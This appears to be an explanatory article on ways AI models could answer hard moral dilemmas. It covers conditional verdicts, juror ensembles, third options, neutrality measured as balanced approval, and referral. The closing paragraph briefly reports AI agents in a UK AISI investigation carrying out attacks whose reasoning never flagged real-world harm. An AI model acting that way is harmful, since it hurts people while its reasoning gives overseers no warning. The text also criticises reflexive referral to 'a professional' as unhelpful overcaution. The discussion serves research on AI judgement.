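| Proposal | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Verdict, in clear cases | She's stealing patients' morphine. Report her today. |
| Conditional verdict | If she has already had a warning, report her. If nobody has spoken to her, do that first. |
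| Stated confidence | I lean slightly towards reporting her, mainly because I don't know who else is paying for those hours. |
| Third option | Tell her that you know, and give her until Friday to correct the timesheet herself. |
| Answer both sides find fair | Her co-workers could say that she is taking advantage of them. Her friends could say that a harsh penalty now would do more harm than the missing hours. |
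| Referral | Ask your staff representative, who can talk it through without opening a case. |

A model has to identify which cases are clear to follow the first two proposals. Wang suggests a method, based on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which an AI agent contains many "jurors" that weigh the relevant values slightly differently. The agent has a preference if every juror favours the same option, and faces a hard choice if they disagree.

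In the scholarship example, suppose reasonable jurors give merit between 30% and 70% of the weight. Under the first scale, they would all choose student B. Under the second, they would split, and a conditional answer would be better. Wang hasn't built such a system, and somebody would have to decide which jurors count as reasonable. But developers using the method would at least have to state a range of acceptable values that other people could criticise.

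A short explanation of what the model is unsure about would be more useful than a single confidence figure, which would be easier to produce but could mislead. Wang notes that a model may spread its probability evenly because it lacks information, because the options are equal, or because neither is better in Chang's sense. If a model is 55% in favour of reporting, you don't know whether to look for more facts, toss a coin or think harder about what you value.

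This kind of doubt may be hard to teach a model. Developers often train models on people's choices, and Wang notes that a choice doesn't reveal how the person arrived at it. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after much thought. Letting people answer "neither is better, but they aren't equal" would help only if they could distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, which most people have never had to do.

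### Third options

Suggesting an alternative to the two choices is often the most natural response to a dilemma. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* tested this on 307 dilemmas, some adapted from film plots and others about choices that AI systems might face. When a compromise and a reframed version of the problem were added to the original choices, people picked one of these two additions about 61% of the time.

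The models' choices depended on who had written the new options. The 15 models chose a new option 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. For people, the figures were 60% and 62%. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the comparison isn't exact, but people judged the same dilemmas and showed almost no difference. Perhaps models prefer options that read like their own writing. If so, a model that recommends a compromise it invented is a poor judge of whether that compromise is good.

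The models' options compared well with people's. GPT-5's compromises won 58% of head-to-head comparisons overall, and people's won 29%. GPT-5 did less well on practicality, where its reframed options won 44% of comparisons and people's won 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's won 59%. Nobody tried the plans, so these figures only measure how practical they sounded.

A third option can also be a way of avoiding the question. For example, "Talk to her first" is good advice only for someone who hasn't already done so. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, both people and models rarely chose a third option, apparently because they favoured a firm decision when someone could get hurt. The instructions also stressed ethics, feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have made compromises more popular.

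### Answers that both sides find fair

Stray proposes a test of neutrality, maximum equal approval, that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. On a controversial question, a model should give the reply that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view. Approval should also be equal on each side.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality formally. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the average approval of a reply among people on each side of an issue. The method first discards any reply for which another reply would please one side more without pleasing the other less, then chooses the remaining reply with the smallest gap, $|s_1-s_2|$. Without the first step, a reply that everyone hated equally would count as neutral.

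They tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues, including abortion and gun control. The prompts came from real posts on Reddit, and participants didn't know which model had written the reply they were rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average approval scores included these:

| Reply | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
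| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, a short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced reply came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of reply did so on more than 15%. It also lost surprisingly little approval compared with a reply that took the participant's own side. Both sides gave Grok's default replies similar but lower scores, which shows why equal approval isn't enough.

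These averages don't show that some people objected strongly to balanced replies. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 points when a reply about abortion also presented the other side, and liberals' approval fell by 14 points when a reply about moving police funding to social services did. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Few people disliked the balanced replies, but those who did complained of false balance more often than people who disliked the default replies.

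That complaint points to a real limit of the method, because two sides can approve of the same reply and both be wrong. Stray defends the method by arguing that people have equal dignity, even if their views aren't equally good. This is a reasonable basis for discussing elections or abortion with the public. Someone still has to decide who counts as a side, though, and Stray accepts that a model can't present every fringe belief in every answer. The timesheet case has no opposing camps to survey, and a fair account of both views may not help you decide what to do by five o'clock.

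*Clash of Languages* (2026) uses a rubric from Anthropic that measures neutrality without asking the public. A judge model compares a model's replies to requests from opposite sides of an issue, rates how even-handed they are, and scores each reply separately for refusal and hedging. If the model argues readily for one side and adds caveats only for the other, the two replies will get different hedging scores. Researchers could adapt this to personal dilemmas by comparing how much a model hedges when it recommends acting and when it recommends doing nothing.

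### Referral to a person

Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. She worries about error, but she also believes that people create some of their own values by committing to an option, and that a machine choosing for them would cut that process short. In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she warns that on the present path "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment".

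Referring users to someone else does little to change who decides when a chatbot only gives advice, since they can already ignore the advice. Referral helps when another person knows something the model doesn't, such as what happens to employees after a report. It helps much less if the model sends every difficult question to "a professional", because the user may have turned to a chatbot after finding nobody else to ask.

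Referring hard choices to a person matters more when a model acts on someone's behalf, but there may be little time to do so. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous, as Wang points out, and the same could be true in some medical and military uses. Referral works better for decisions that are rare and can wait.

The agent also has to notice that it faces a moral choice. In many of the attacks in the UK AISI investigation, the model's written reasoning never mentioned possible real-world harm, so a rule requiring the agent to stop and ask about hard choices would have done little to prevent those attacks.
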